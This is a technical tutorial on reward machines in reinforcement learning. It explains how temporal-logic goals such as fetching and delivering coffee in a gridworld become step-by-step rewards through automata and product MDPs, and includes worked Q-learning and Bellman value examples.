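# Reward machines and product MDPs: turning temporal goals into step-by-step rewards

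## Temporal goals, rewards and Markov decision processes

A reward machine is a finite-state machine (a small fixed set of states with rules for moving between them) that tracks progress through a task and rewards a learning agent accordingly. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Someone has to program those rewards, but the task is often most naturally described as a temporal goal. This is a requirement on a whole sequence of events, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it, or repeatedly visiting every room on a ward. Standard learning algorithms need a reward after every step, which a reward machine supplies.

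Work on rewarding temporal goals predates reward machines. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, attached values to formulas of a temporal logic and gave an algorithm that turns the result into an ordinary decision problem. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first published the idea of reward machines in 2018 and gave the full account in *Reward Machines* (2020). Both lines of work start from the same model of an agent and its surroundings.

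### Markov decision processes and return

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. The environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current transition (s, a, s′).

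In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) instead give it access to a simulator or the real system through two functions. One resets the system to its initial state, and the other takes an action and samples the next state.

Some MDPs have terminal states, where the episode ends and after which no reward counts. The total reward is the same if the process instead runs forever and each terminal state leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

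A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. To compare policies one has to add up rewards, and there are two common ways of doing it. The discounted return from step t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where γ lies below 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its face value. Take γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1. If it arrives on the twelfth move it is worth 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, at the start; on the sixteenth move it is worth about 0.21. An optimal agent therefore takes the shorter route. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow γ = 1. That is harmless if every episode ends, but the sum is infinite if a fixed positive reward keeps coming.

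The limit-average reward is the long-run reward per step of an unending run:

lim (1/t)(r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{t−1}) as t goes to infinity.

Alur and colleagues take the expected average and use a limit inferior, which exists even when the average does not converge. The two measures treat a finished task differently. Under the limit average, a single reward of 1 averages out to 0, so a policy that delivers one coffee scores the same as one that never delivers any. If the reward of 1 arrives at every step after the delivery, the average is 1, no matter how many moves the delivery took.

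### Q-learning

The Q-value q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The Q-values of an optimal policy, written q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

q*(s, a) = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max_{a′} q*(s′, a′) ]

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Given q*, an agent behaves optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value.

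Q-learning estimates these values from experience, without the transition probabilities. After each step the algorithm moves its current estimate q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, r + γ max_{a′} q(s′, a′). If s′ is a terminal state, the target is r alone, because no later rewards count.

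This rule matters when deciding what happens after a task is done. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for its last move, with α = 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0. If the move ends the episode, the target is 1, and repeated visits raise the estimate to 0.5, then 0.75, and on towards 1. Now suppose the episode continues and every later step also gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the next state has a value of 10, so the move's target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The same move, with the same immediate reward, now has a learned value ten times as high.

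Q-learning with a table that has one entry for each state and action converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. It is also off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy from steps that another policy generated. Alur and colleagues note that variants of Q-learning for limit-average reward have convergence proofs under extra assumptions about the MDP.

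### The office gridworld

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate their work with a small grid of rooms, where the agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. The agent picks up coffee at cells marked for coffee and mail at the cell marked for mail, and it delivers whatever it is carrying when it reaches the office. Other marked cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Four more, marked A, B, C and D, are places to visit. In the basic task, the agent must bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration.

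If the environment state consists only of the agent's cell, moving from the corridor into the office is always the same transition (s, a, s′). The move should earn a reward of 1 if the agent has already picked up coffee, because it then completes the task, and 0 otherwise. A function r(s, a, s′) can't return both values for the same transition, so the reward for this task is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on history.

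The missing history also makes it harder for the agent to choose its actions. If the coffee is at the west end of a straight corridor, the office is at the east end and the agent starts in the middle, it has to walk west first and then back east through the same cells. It cannot do this with a deterministic policy based only on the current cell, because it would always take the same action in each cell. With a randomised policy, it can succeed only by wandering.

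*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) uses a variant in which bringing coffee earns a reward only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that must make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

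In the coffee task, adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has coffee makes the reward Markovian again. Other tasks need more memory. For example, rewarding the agent according to what was true exactly k steps ago requires k extra bits. Thiébaux and colleagues warn that building a suitable state space by hand can be very difficult in general, which is why researchers want to build it automatically from a description of the task.

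### Labels and linear temporal logic

Such a description should refer to events, such as "coffee", "office" or "decoration", rather than grid coordinates. Logicians call these events propositions. A labelling function L maps each transition (s, a, s′) to a label, the set of events that hold at that step. The label is {coffee} when the agent steps onto the coffee cell and the empty set when it steps onto an unmarked cell. Alur and colleagues label states instead of transitions, which makes no difference in the gridworld because the event depends only on the cell the agent enters.

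A run of the agent thus leaves behind a sequence of labels. Compare these two, with ∅ for the empty set:

- ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office}
- ∅, ∅, ∅, {office}

Both sequences end with the same label, but only the upper one is a delivery, so a correct reward must depend on the whole sequence.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for making such judgements. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and a few operators that refer to time. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to follow LTL specifications, gives the usual reading of the two simplest operators.

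- F φ ("eventually") requires φ to hold at least once, now or later. F office means that the agent reaches the office at some point.
- G φ ("always") requires φ to hold at every step from now on. G ¬decoration means that the agent never steps on a decoration.
- φ U ψ ("until") requires ψ to hold at some step and φ to hold at every step before it. The formula ¬decoration U office means that the agent reaches the office and breaks nothing on the way there.

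After the agent arrives, "until" imposes no further requirement, so the agent may trample anything. Thiébaux and colleagues use a weak version, in which ψ need never happen as long as φ keeps holding. An agent that stands still forever in an empty cell satisfies weak "until" but not the ordinary version, so a designer has to know which version a tool implements.

Operators can nest. F (coffee ∧ F office) requires coffee at some step and the office at that step or later, which captures the order of the errand. Adding the requirement to avoid the decorations until reaching the office gives the whole task: ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)).

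An LTL formula is either true or false of an entire infinite run, so Alur and colleagues define the value of a policy under an LTL specification as the probability that its run satisfies the formula. This definition includes no discounting and gives no credit for individual steps. To use Q-learning, one must still convert the formula into rewards, and the right conversion depends on the kind of goal the formula expresses.

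### Goals achieved once, maintained, or met again and again

In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) classify temporal requirements by looking at the finite beginnings of a run. They were writing about programs such as operating systems, which keep interacting with their surroundings and have no final result to check. The classification applies directly to agents too.

A formula such as F goal requires something to happen at least once. Manna and Pnueli call this a guarantee property, meaning that some finite beginning of the run must contain the good event. Once an observer sees the coffee arrive, they know that F goal is true and can stop watching. Until then, they can't tell whether it is true, because the coffee may still come.

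By contrast, a maintained condition, G safe, requires every beginning of the run to be free of violations. One broken decoration is enough to violate it permanently, but no finite number of careful steps can confirm it. This is a safety property, and its negation is a guarantee property. For example, violating G ¬decoration means achieving F decoration. A designer can therefore treat a violation as another event that happens once. In the coffee task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, stepping on a decoration ends the episode without reward.

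A safety condition on its own is easy to satisfy. Manna and Pnueli recall a textbook mistake in specifying programs that share a resource. The specification forbids two processes from using the resource at the same time but omits the requirement that each process eventually get its turn. A program that never lets any process use the resource meets this specification. In a gridworld, an agent can do the same by never moving, which is why practical tasks usually combine a safety condition with something the agent has to achieve.

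Some goals must be met again and again. Such a goal is written GF goal, which means that at every step the goal is being met now or will be met later. Examples include a robot patrolling a ward and an office agent that must keep bringing the mail. Manna and Pnueli call this a recurrence property, because infinitely many prefixes of the run must end in the good event. No finite stretch of behaviour can prove or refute it. Automata theorists express it with a Büchi condition, which requires some accepting transition to occur infinitely often.

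With a GF goal, there is always a next occurrence to work towards, so continuing reward has an obvious purpose. With an F goal, once the good event has occurred, such as a delivery, the formula stays true whatever the agent does next. The formula does not specify whether the agent should be rewarded for those later steps.

Thiébaux and colleagues write the alternatives as separate reward formulas in a logic for describing the past. One formula gives a reward only at the first state where the goal holds. Another gives a reward at that state and at every state after it. A simpler rule gives a reward whenever the goal condition holds, regardless of what came before.

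A two-state example of theirs shows the difference. The goal condition is false in the starting state and true in the other state, where the agent can stay or go back. The reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent is rewarded only the first time the condition holds, arriving in the second state is worth 1, and it makes no difference whether the agent then stays or leaves. If the agent is rewarded at every step from that first time onward, arriving is worth 10, and staying or leaving still makes no difference. If the agent is rewarded whenever the condition holds, arriving is worth 10 only if the agent stays, so an optimal agent stays forever.

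F goal is true of the run in all three cases. If the run continues after the goal is reached, the designer has to decide whether the later steps earn any reward. Many designs avoid this choice by ending the episode. *RM-VLM* (2026), for example, derives reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and ends the episode as soon as the machine reaches an accepting or a rejecting state.

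## Writing a temporal goal as a reward machine

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, but a reward machine must specify a number for every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set P of propositions as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩.

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, none of which belong to U. (This F is a set and has nothing to do with the operator F, "eventually".)
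- δ_u : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the state-transition function. 2^P is the set of all possible labels, so δ_u gives the next machine state for each current state and label.
- δ_r : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] is the state-reward function. It assigns an ordinary Markovian reward function to each machine state.

Suppose the machine is in state u and the agent moves from s to s′ by action a. The machine reads the label L(s, a, s′) and moves to u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)). The agent receives r(s, a, s′), where r = δ_r(u) is the reward function of the state the machine just left. If u′ is in F, the episode ends. For a task that never ends, the designer leaves F empty.

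Most examples use a *simple* reward machine, in which δ_r : U × 2^P → ℝ maps the machine state and the label to a reward. Every simple machine is also a full reward machine, with δ_r′(u)(s, a, s′) = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′)). A full reward machine can also give rewards that depend on details the labels do not record, such as a penalty for the fuel each action uses.

Apart from the terminal states, both versions are standard objects in automata theory. The full version is a Moore machine, whose output depends on its state, and the simple version is a Mealy machine, whose output depends on the transition. For machines that output numbers, the Mealy form sometimes needs fewer states than the Moore form.

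### The coffee machine, edge by edge

The office task (bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration) needs two machine states and a terminal state. In u₀ the agent has no coffee yet, and in u₁ it has some.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | ¬coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
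| u₁ | ¬office ∧ ¬decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office ∧ ¬decoration | terminal | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |

Each condition covers many labels at once. The gridworld has eight kinds of event, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labels, and six rows cover 512 combinations of state and label. Since δ_u is a function, each label must satisfy exactly one condition in each state. The delivery row therefore includes ¬decoration, even though no cell in the grid is both an office and a decoration.

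On the label sequence ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office}, the machine stays in u₀, moves to u₁, stays there and then terminates, giving rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. On ∅, ∅, ∅, {office}, it stays in u₀ and all four rewards are 0. Visiting the office without coffee is not penalized, and the agent can still go back for coffee.

The reward of 1 is on an edge into a terminal state, so the agent can receive it only once. Redirecting that edge changes the task. If it leads back to u₀, the agent receives 1 for every fresh coffee it delivers. If it leads to a new state u₂ with a loop that gives a reward of 1, the agent receives 1 at every step after the first delivery. If the loop gives 0, the agent receives nothing more. In each case, the designer makes the choice explicit. A later section covers what these choices are worth to an optimal agent.

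Toro Icarte and colleagues also give a machine for delivering both coffee and mail. Besides the terminal state, it needs four states, one each for when the agent has neither item, only the coffee, only the mail, or both. In general, collecting k items in any order takes 2^k states, so ten items take 1,024.

### What a reward machine can express

A machine with a single state u₀ can express any Markovian reward function R by setting δ_r(u₀) = R and staying in u₀. With more states, the machine can reward the same transition differently after different histories. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the limit using regular expressions, which are patterns built from single symbols by sequence, choice and repetition. The reward can depend on history only through which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches.

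A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without an upper limit. Suppose a designer wants to reward an agent when its number of steps to the right equals its number of earlier steps to the left. If the machine has n states, at least two of the n + 1 possible left-step counts from 0 to n, say i and j, must leave it in the same state. It then responds identically in both cases, so after i steps to the right it gives the reward either in both or in neither, although it should do so only when the left count was i. A machine can count up to a fixed limit. For example, one that rewards the fifth visit to a room needs five states, for zero to four earlier visits, and a terminal state.

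The most familiar temporal logics can express less than reward machines can. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that the past-time logic of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove cannot express a reward for runs of even length in which p holds throughout. A reward machine can express it with three states: an even number of steps so far, an odd number so far, and p already violated. LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs, has the same limitation. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) therefore uses linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions to LTLf and can describe everything that a finite automaton can recognise.

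For example, a physician should repeatedly check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), and should upload the records (c) occasionally and always at the end. As a regular expression, this is ((a; b)*; c)*, where the star means "any number of times". The equivalent LTLf formula has five clauses. If a, b and c can happen at the same time, an equivalent formula may be much longer or may not exist.

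A standard machine can handle numerical quantities if the designer turns them into propositions first. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) does this for the Cart Pole problem, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It defines "failure" as a pole angle of at least 12° or a cart position at least 2.4 from the centre. In a symbolic variant, the designer writes such inequalities directly on the machine's edges, so it needs no separate labelling function. To count without a limit, the machine would need an external memory, such as a counter, which Toro Icarte and colleagues leave to future work.

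A true-or-false formula gives the agent no feedback until it succeeds, which may take a very long time on a long task. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) instead uses a quantitative version of LTLf, in which a formula has a numerical value. It builds reward monitors from these formulas that give the agent graded rewards throughout the run.

### From a formula to an automaton to a machine

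Designers don't have to write the edges themselves. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues (2019) propose reward machines as a common format that software can translate other languages into. These include regular expressions, several variants of LTL, and subsets of the specification language TLA+ and the agent-programming language Golog. A learning algorithm for reward machines then works for all of them, and a designer can combine rewards written in different languages.

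The translation starts from pairs (r : φ), where r is a reward and φ is a formula over finite runs. After every step, the history so far counts as a complete finite run. If it satisfies φ, the agent receives r.

The software first converts each formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA reads a sequence of labels, moving from state to state, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in one of its accepting states. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. The software then adds rewards. The machine keeps the automaton's states and transitions, and it pays r on every transition into an accepting state. With n formulas, the machine runs n automata side by side. Its state is a list (q₁, …, q_n), and on label σ it pays

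Σ_k r_k · 1[δ_k(q_k, σ) ∈ F_k]

where F_k is the set of accepting states of automaton k, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives the same rewards as the original pairs. The number of machine states is at most the product of the automata's sizes, so three automata with four states each give at most 64.

An accepting state here is different from a terminal state as Toro Icarte and colleagues define it. Entering a terminal state ends the episode. The translated machine gives the reward when it enters an accepting state, and the run continues because the machine has no terminal states.

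F office shows this effect. The automaton waits in q₀ until the agent reaches the office, then moves to q₁, an accepting sink state, which it never leaves. Every transition into q₁ gives a reward, including the loop from q₁ to itself. De Giacomo and colleagues draw the same machine for "eventually a". It gives a reward of 1 when a first occurs and at every later step, whatever the agent does.

Camacho and colleagues had to deal with this when they translated the coffee task. Their formula is

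G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G (coffee → G (office ↔ final))

where "final" is true only at the last step of the finite run. The first two parts describe the task. The third requires that, once the agent has coffee, it is at the office at the last step and at no earlier one. The history ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office} satisfies all three parts, so the agent receives its reward. One step later, the office visit is no longer the last step, the third part fails and the payment stops.

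They say the extra clause is there to prevent a second reward for being in the office after getting the coffee. But without it, their reward rule would give the agent 1 at every later step, wherever it was, until it broke a decoration, because every longer history would still satisfy the first two parts.

Translation can also produce very large machines, because the automaton's size is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a reward that reaches this bound. The agent performs various sequences of n actions and, on a command, must repeat one that it has already performed. The formula's length grows only with the square of n, but the machine's state has to record which sequences have occurred. With two actions and n = 5, there are 32 possible sequences and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of them. Brafman and colleagues consider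 the automata manageable in most practical cases.

### Whether a satisfied formula pays once or repeatedly

The rule of giving a reward whenever the history so far satisfies a formula predates reward machines. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues proposed attaching rewards to past-time formulas and giving each state the sum of the rewards for the formulas its history satisfies. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) defines such a formula as true of a history if it holds at the latest state, looking back over the earlier ones.

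The reward therefore continues only as long as the formula stays true as the history grows. Once the goal is reached, "the goal has held at some point" stays true forever, so the reward repeats at every step. "The goal holds now and never held before" is true only when the goal is first reached, so the reward is given once. Bacchus and colleagues allowed both, along with intermediate cases such as rewarding the goal at most once every k steps, or only its first occurrence after each command.

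Thiébaux and colleagues use a forward-looking logic called $FLTL, in which the designer writes the symbol $ inside a formula to mean that the agent receives the reward now. The agent receives only the rewards required to make the formula true, so G (g → $) gives a reward when g holds and at no other time. By design, the logic has no way to write a plain "eventually g", so a designer who wants to reward reaching a goal has to specify which steps earn the reward.

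The algorithm reads the run state by state and rewrites the formula at each state to express what remains to be satisfied. With ¬g U (g ∧ $), where U is the weak "until", the formula would be false without a reward when g first holds, so the algorithm gives one. The remaining formula then simplifies to "true", and no more rewards follow. With G (g → G $), the remaining formula after the first g includes G $, which requires a reward at every later step.

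They also combine the two kinds of reward. One formula gives a reward of 5.2 the first time p holds, and another gives 7.3 at every step from when q first holds. If q first holds at step 3 and p at step 5, the rewards from step 1 are 0, 0, 7.3, 7.3, 12.5, and then 7.3 at every later step.

Brafman and colleagues return to the rule of 1996 and apply it to LDLf. All three languages can express both kinds of payment for a goal g:

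| Language | Pays only the first time | Pays from the first time onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Past-time LTL (Bacchus and colleagues) | g now, and never before | g now or at some earlier step |
| $FLTL (Thiébaux and colleagues) | ¬g U (g ∧ $) | G (g → G $) |
| LDLf (Brafman and colleagues) | ⟨(¬g)*; g⟩end | ⟨true*; g; true*⟩end |

In the LDLf formulas, the pattern in angle brackets must match the whole history up to the current step. The pattern (¬g)*; g matches only a history that ends with the first g. Adding true* at the end allows any number of steps after that g.

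A formula that makes sense as a requirement on a complete run can have odd effects under this rule. One of Brafman and colleagues' examples is G (request → F coffee), meaning that every request for coffee is eventually followed by coffee. A history satisfies it whenever no request is outstanding. If the designer attaches a reward of 1 to it, the agent receives 1 at every step before anyone has asked for coffee. The reward stops when someone makes a request and resumes when the agent brings coffee. To reward each delivery only once, the designer needs a formula that is true only at the step when the coffee arrives.

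Brafman and colleagues also describe a way to reward only complete runs. They add an action called *stop*, which makes a new proposition *done* true and prevents any further action. Each reward formula φ becomes done ∧ φ, so the agent receives each reward at most once, when it stops. This can change the best behaviour, because the agent must make as many formulas as possible true at the same time and gets no reward for a formula that was true only earlier.

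De Giacomo and colleagues keep the basic rule but also offer a finer one, which they call a monitoring reward. It has the form (φ, r, c, s, f), where φ is a formula and the other four are numbers. The agent receives r when φ is true but could still become false, c when it is false but could still become true, s when it is permanently true, and f when it is permanently false. They prove that once either permanent condition holds, it continues to hold, and they note that the agent then keeps receiving the same reward. Tracking four conditions instead of one requires no extra machine states.

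Their version of the Taxi problem, in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place, is

(F (pickup ∧ F dropoff), 0, −1, +20, 0)

In the original problem, the taxi earns 20 for a successful drop-off and loses 1 for every step it takes. Under the monitoring reward, it also loses 1 per step until the drop-off, but it then earns 20 at that step and at every later one. The two rewards agree only if the episode ends at the drop-off.

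The same example includes a penalty for illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, (F bad_action, −10, 0, 0, 0), but as written the penalty never applies. The −10 applies only while the formula is true but could still become false, and once a bad action has occurred, F bad_action can never become false. Moving the −10 to the position for "permanently true" would penalize the taxi at every step after its first mistake. For the taxi to be penalized once per mistake, the formula has to describe the present step, as in F (bad_action ∧ final), and the −10 has to stay in its original position.

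Such an error would be easier to spot in a hand-written reward machine, because each reward is a number on an edge. But the designer has to fill in every edge, which becomes impractical for large tasks.

### Machines learned from data or generated from text

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that an algorithm can also learn a reward machine from data or demonstrations. The usual aim is to find a small machine that reproduces the rewards in a set of recorded runs. For example, one run might be ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office}, with a final reward of 1, and another ∅, ∅, ∅, {office}, with no reward. A simple machine with one state can't reproduce these rewards because it would give the same reward for {office} in both runs. A machine with two states can, if coffee moves it from the first state to the second and the office earns 1 only in the second.

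If the recordings stop at the delivery, however, they contain no evidence about what should happen next. After giving the reward, the two-state machine could stay in its second state, so that the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it re-enters the office, even without new coffee. It could also return to its first state, so that the agent has to fetch another coffee. Both machines fit the data and have two states, so preferring the smaller machine does not decide between them. Recordings that include the steps after the delivery and their rewards would.

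Camacho and colleagues suggested in 2019 that software could in principle translate controlled subsets of natural language into reward machines. Machines generated from ordinary language have a similar gap, because a request such as "bring coffee to the office" does not cover the steps after the delivery. *RM-VLM* avoids this gap by ending the episode when the task is complete.

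## Combining the reward machine with the environment

Q-learning and similar algorithms need an MDP. A reward machine has no actions or transition probabilities, so it is not an MDP, and the environment's state does not record progress on the task. The product MDP combines the reward machine with the environment. Each of its states is a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state, such as "in the corridor, with coffee".

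### The construction

Toro Icarte and colleagues define the product as follows.

- The states are all pairs in S × (U ∪ F), and the machine half of the pair starts at u₀.
- The actions and the discount factor are those of the environment.
- From ⟨s, u⟩, action a leads to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine's next state, and with probability 0 otherwise. If u is in U, the next state is δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)). If u is in F, the machine stays in u.
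- The reward for the transition is δ_r(u)(s, a, s′) if u is in U, and 0 if u is in F.

Only the environment's move involves chance. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, show this by splitting the transition probability into two factors:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(u′ | s′, u)

For a deterministic machine, the second factor is always 0 or 1. The first factor does not contain u, so progress through the task never changes how the environment responds to an action. If carrying coffee made a robot slower, the designer would have to record in s as well whether the robot is carrying coffee.

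The reward rule gives no reward once the machine is in a terminal state, so the return is the same whether the environment keeps running or the software ends the episode. An accepting sink is in U, not F, so the rule does not apply to it, and a loop there that gives a reward of 1 continues to do so in the product.

### Why a policy earns the same return in both descriptions

One can describe the agent's situation as an environment with a reward machine running beside it, or as a single product MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return under both descriptions.

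To see why, take any run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of the environment. The machine is deterministic and always starts in u₀, so the run fixes every later machine state. Each run of the environment therefore matches exactly one run of the product, and deleting the machine states from the product run gives back the original. If the agent follows a policy π(a | s, u), the first t steps have the same probability in both descriptions, namely the product of the terms

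π(a_i | s_i, u_i) · p(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i)

for i from 0 to t − 1. The machine's own moves contribute only factors of 1. The reward at step i is also the same, δ_r(u_i)(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}), until the machine terminates. With equal probabilities and equal rewards, the expected sums are equal. Nothing in the argument depends on discounting, so it holds for limit-average reward as well.

A policy for the product looks only at the current pair, but in the original environment it needs a memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, write the translation as

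π_h(a | s, τ) = π_Prod(a | s, δ_u*(u₀, L(τ)))

where τ is the sequence of environment states so far and δ_u* runs the machine through all their labels. The memory is finite, because the machine state is all the policy uses from τ. It is also sufficient. A finite MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent in the product gains nothing by remembering more of its past than the machine does.

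The equality holds for the rewards written on the machine, whether or not they match what the designer wanted. If a designer forgets to stop the rewards after a delivery, the product MDP gives the same unintended rewards.

### A corridor worked in full

The example environment is a corridor of three cells. Cell 0 has the coffee, the agent starts in cell 1, and cell 2 is the office. The agent can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it in the same cell. The reward machine is the one for the coffee task, without the decorations. Its states are "no coffee", "coffee" and the terminal state "done". It reads the label of the cell the agent arrives in and gives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee. The discount factor is 0.9.

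Three cells and three machine states give nine pairs.

| Pair | Reachable? | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, no coffee) | No: arriving in cell 0 provides coffee | – | – |
| (1, no coffee) | Yes: the start | left | 0.81 |
| (2, no coffee) | Yes | left | 0.729 |
| (0, coffee) | Yes | right | 0.9 |
| (1, coffee) | Yes | right | 1 |
| (2, coffee) | No: arriving with coffee completes the task | – | – |
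| (0, done) | No: the episode has ended | – | – |
| (1, done) | No: the episode has ended | – | – |
| (2, done) | Yes: the end | – | 0 |

We compute the values with the Bellman equation, working backwards from the delivery. At (1, coffee), moving right delivers the coffee. The agent receives 1 and nothing afterwards, so the value is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. At (0, coffee), moving right earns nothing but leads to (1, coffee), so the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At the start, moving left leads to (0, coffee), so the value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

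If the agent moves right from the start, it reaches the office empty-handed. Its best move is then to turn back, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so moving right first has a value of only 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66. The optimal route is therefore left, right, right.

In cell 1, the agent should move left if it has no coffee and right if it does. The product can represent this difference because (1, no coffee) and (1, coffee) are separate states.

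If the process continued after the delivery, the agent could also walk from (2, done) to (1, done) and (0, done), but both have value 0. The next section compares other endings, which would change these numbers.

### What an agent that sees only the cell can earn

A deterministic policy based only on the cell cannot complete this errand. If the agent always goes left in cell 1, it never reaches the office, and if it always goes right, it never reaches the coffee, so its return is 0 either way.

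A randomised policy does eventually succeed. Let the agent go left in cell 1 with probability p, and always turn back towards the middle from the other two cells. Its value is y once it is in cell 1 with coffee, and x at the start:

y = (1 − p) + 0.81 p y

x = 0.81 p y + 0.81 (1 − p) x

The factor 0.81 appears because each trip to an end cell and back takes two moves. With a fair coin (p = 0.5), the equations give y ≈ 0.84 and x ≈ 0.57. No other value of p does better, because a bias that speeds up one half of the errand slows down the other half by more. At p = 0.5, the agent needs seven moves on average instead of three. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) has a similar example with three states and no observations, in which the best fixed policy chooses one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

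The agent must observe both the machine state and the environment state. Otherwise, as Trapasso and colleagues note, the problem becomes partially observable, and the guarantees for ordinary MDPs no longer apply.

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested the effect of hiding the machine state. Their agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D on a grid in order. Stepping onto C is correct if the agent has already visited A and B but otherwise fails the task, so the reward looks random to an agent that does not know its progress. They trained agents with tabular Q-learning for 1,000 episodes. The agents that observed the machine state learned the task, while those using an earlier framework that hides it did not learn it reliably. The new framework also adds rewards for intermediate progress, but a version without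 them succeeded as well, so the visible machine state is the more likely cause of the difference.

The machine state can also supply information that the agent can't observe in the environment. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a partially observable environment becomes Markovian if the agent also sees the state of a "perfect" reward machine, one that records everything relevant from the past. A machine designed only to track a task may not be perfect.

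### Simulating the product without knowing the probabilities

The transition rule of the product contains p(s′ | s, a), which a learning agent does not know. It doesn't need to, because software can sample transitions of the product using only the environment's own reset and step functions:

1. To start an episode, reset the environment and put the machine in u₀.
2. To take action a, pass it to the environment, which returns the next state s′.
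3. Look up the label L(s, a, s′), and from it the next machine state u′ and the reward.
4. Give the agent the pair ⟨s′, u′⟩ and the reward.

The wrapper in *rm_environment.py*, part of the code by Toro Icarte and colleagues, appends the machine state to the agent's observation as a list of zeros with a single 1. It ignores any rewards from the environment and ends the episode when either the machine or the environment reaches a terminal state. Q-learning can then run unchanged, with one value for each combination of environment state, machine state and action.

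Alur and colleagues treat the product as the simplest case of what they call a step-wise sampling-based reduction. Such a reduction turns one learning task into another, together with a function that translates policies for the new task back into policies for the old one. The new states and actions and the translation must not depend on the unknown probabilities P. With bars marking the new task, its transition probabilities must have the form

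P̄(s̄, ā, s̄′) = q₁(s̄, ā, s̄′) + E_{a∼α(s̄, ā)} [ q₂(s̄, ā, a, s̄′) · P(β(s̄), a, β(s̄′)) ]

Here β extracts the old state from the new one, and α determines which action to take in the old environment. The term q₁ is the probability of moving to s̄′ without taking a step in the old environment. When the old environment takes a step, q₂ determines which of the matching new states comes next.

For the product, β(s, u) = s, α passes the agent's action on unchanged, and q₁ = 0. The term q₂ is 1 if u′ is the machine's next state and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to the product's transition rule. To use a product policy in the original task, the agent tracks the machine state and follows the policy. Because the returns are equal, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum in the product is also within 0.01 of the optimum in the original task.

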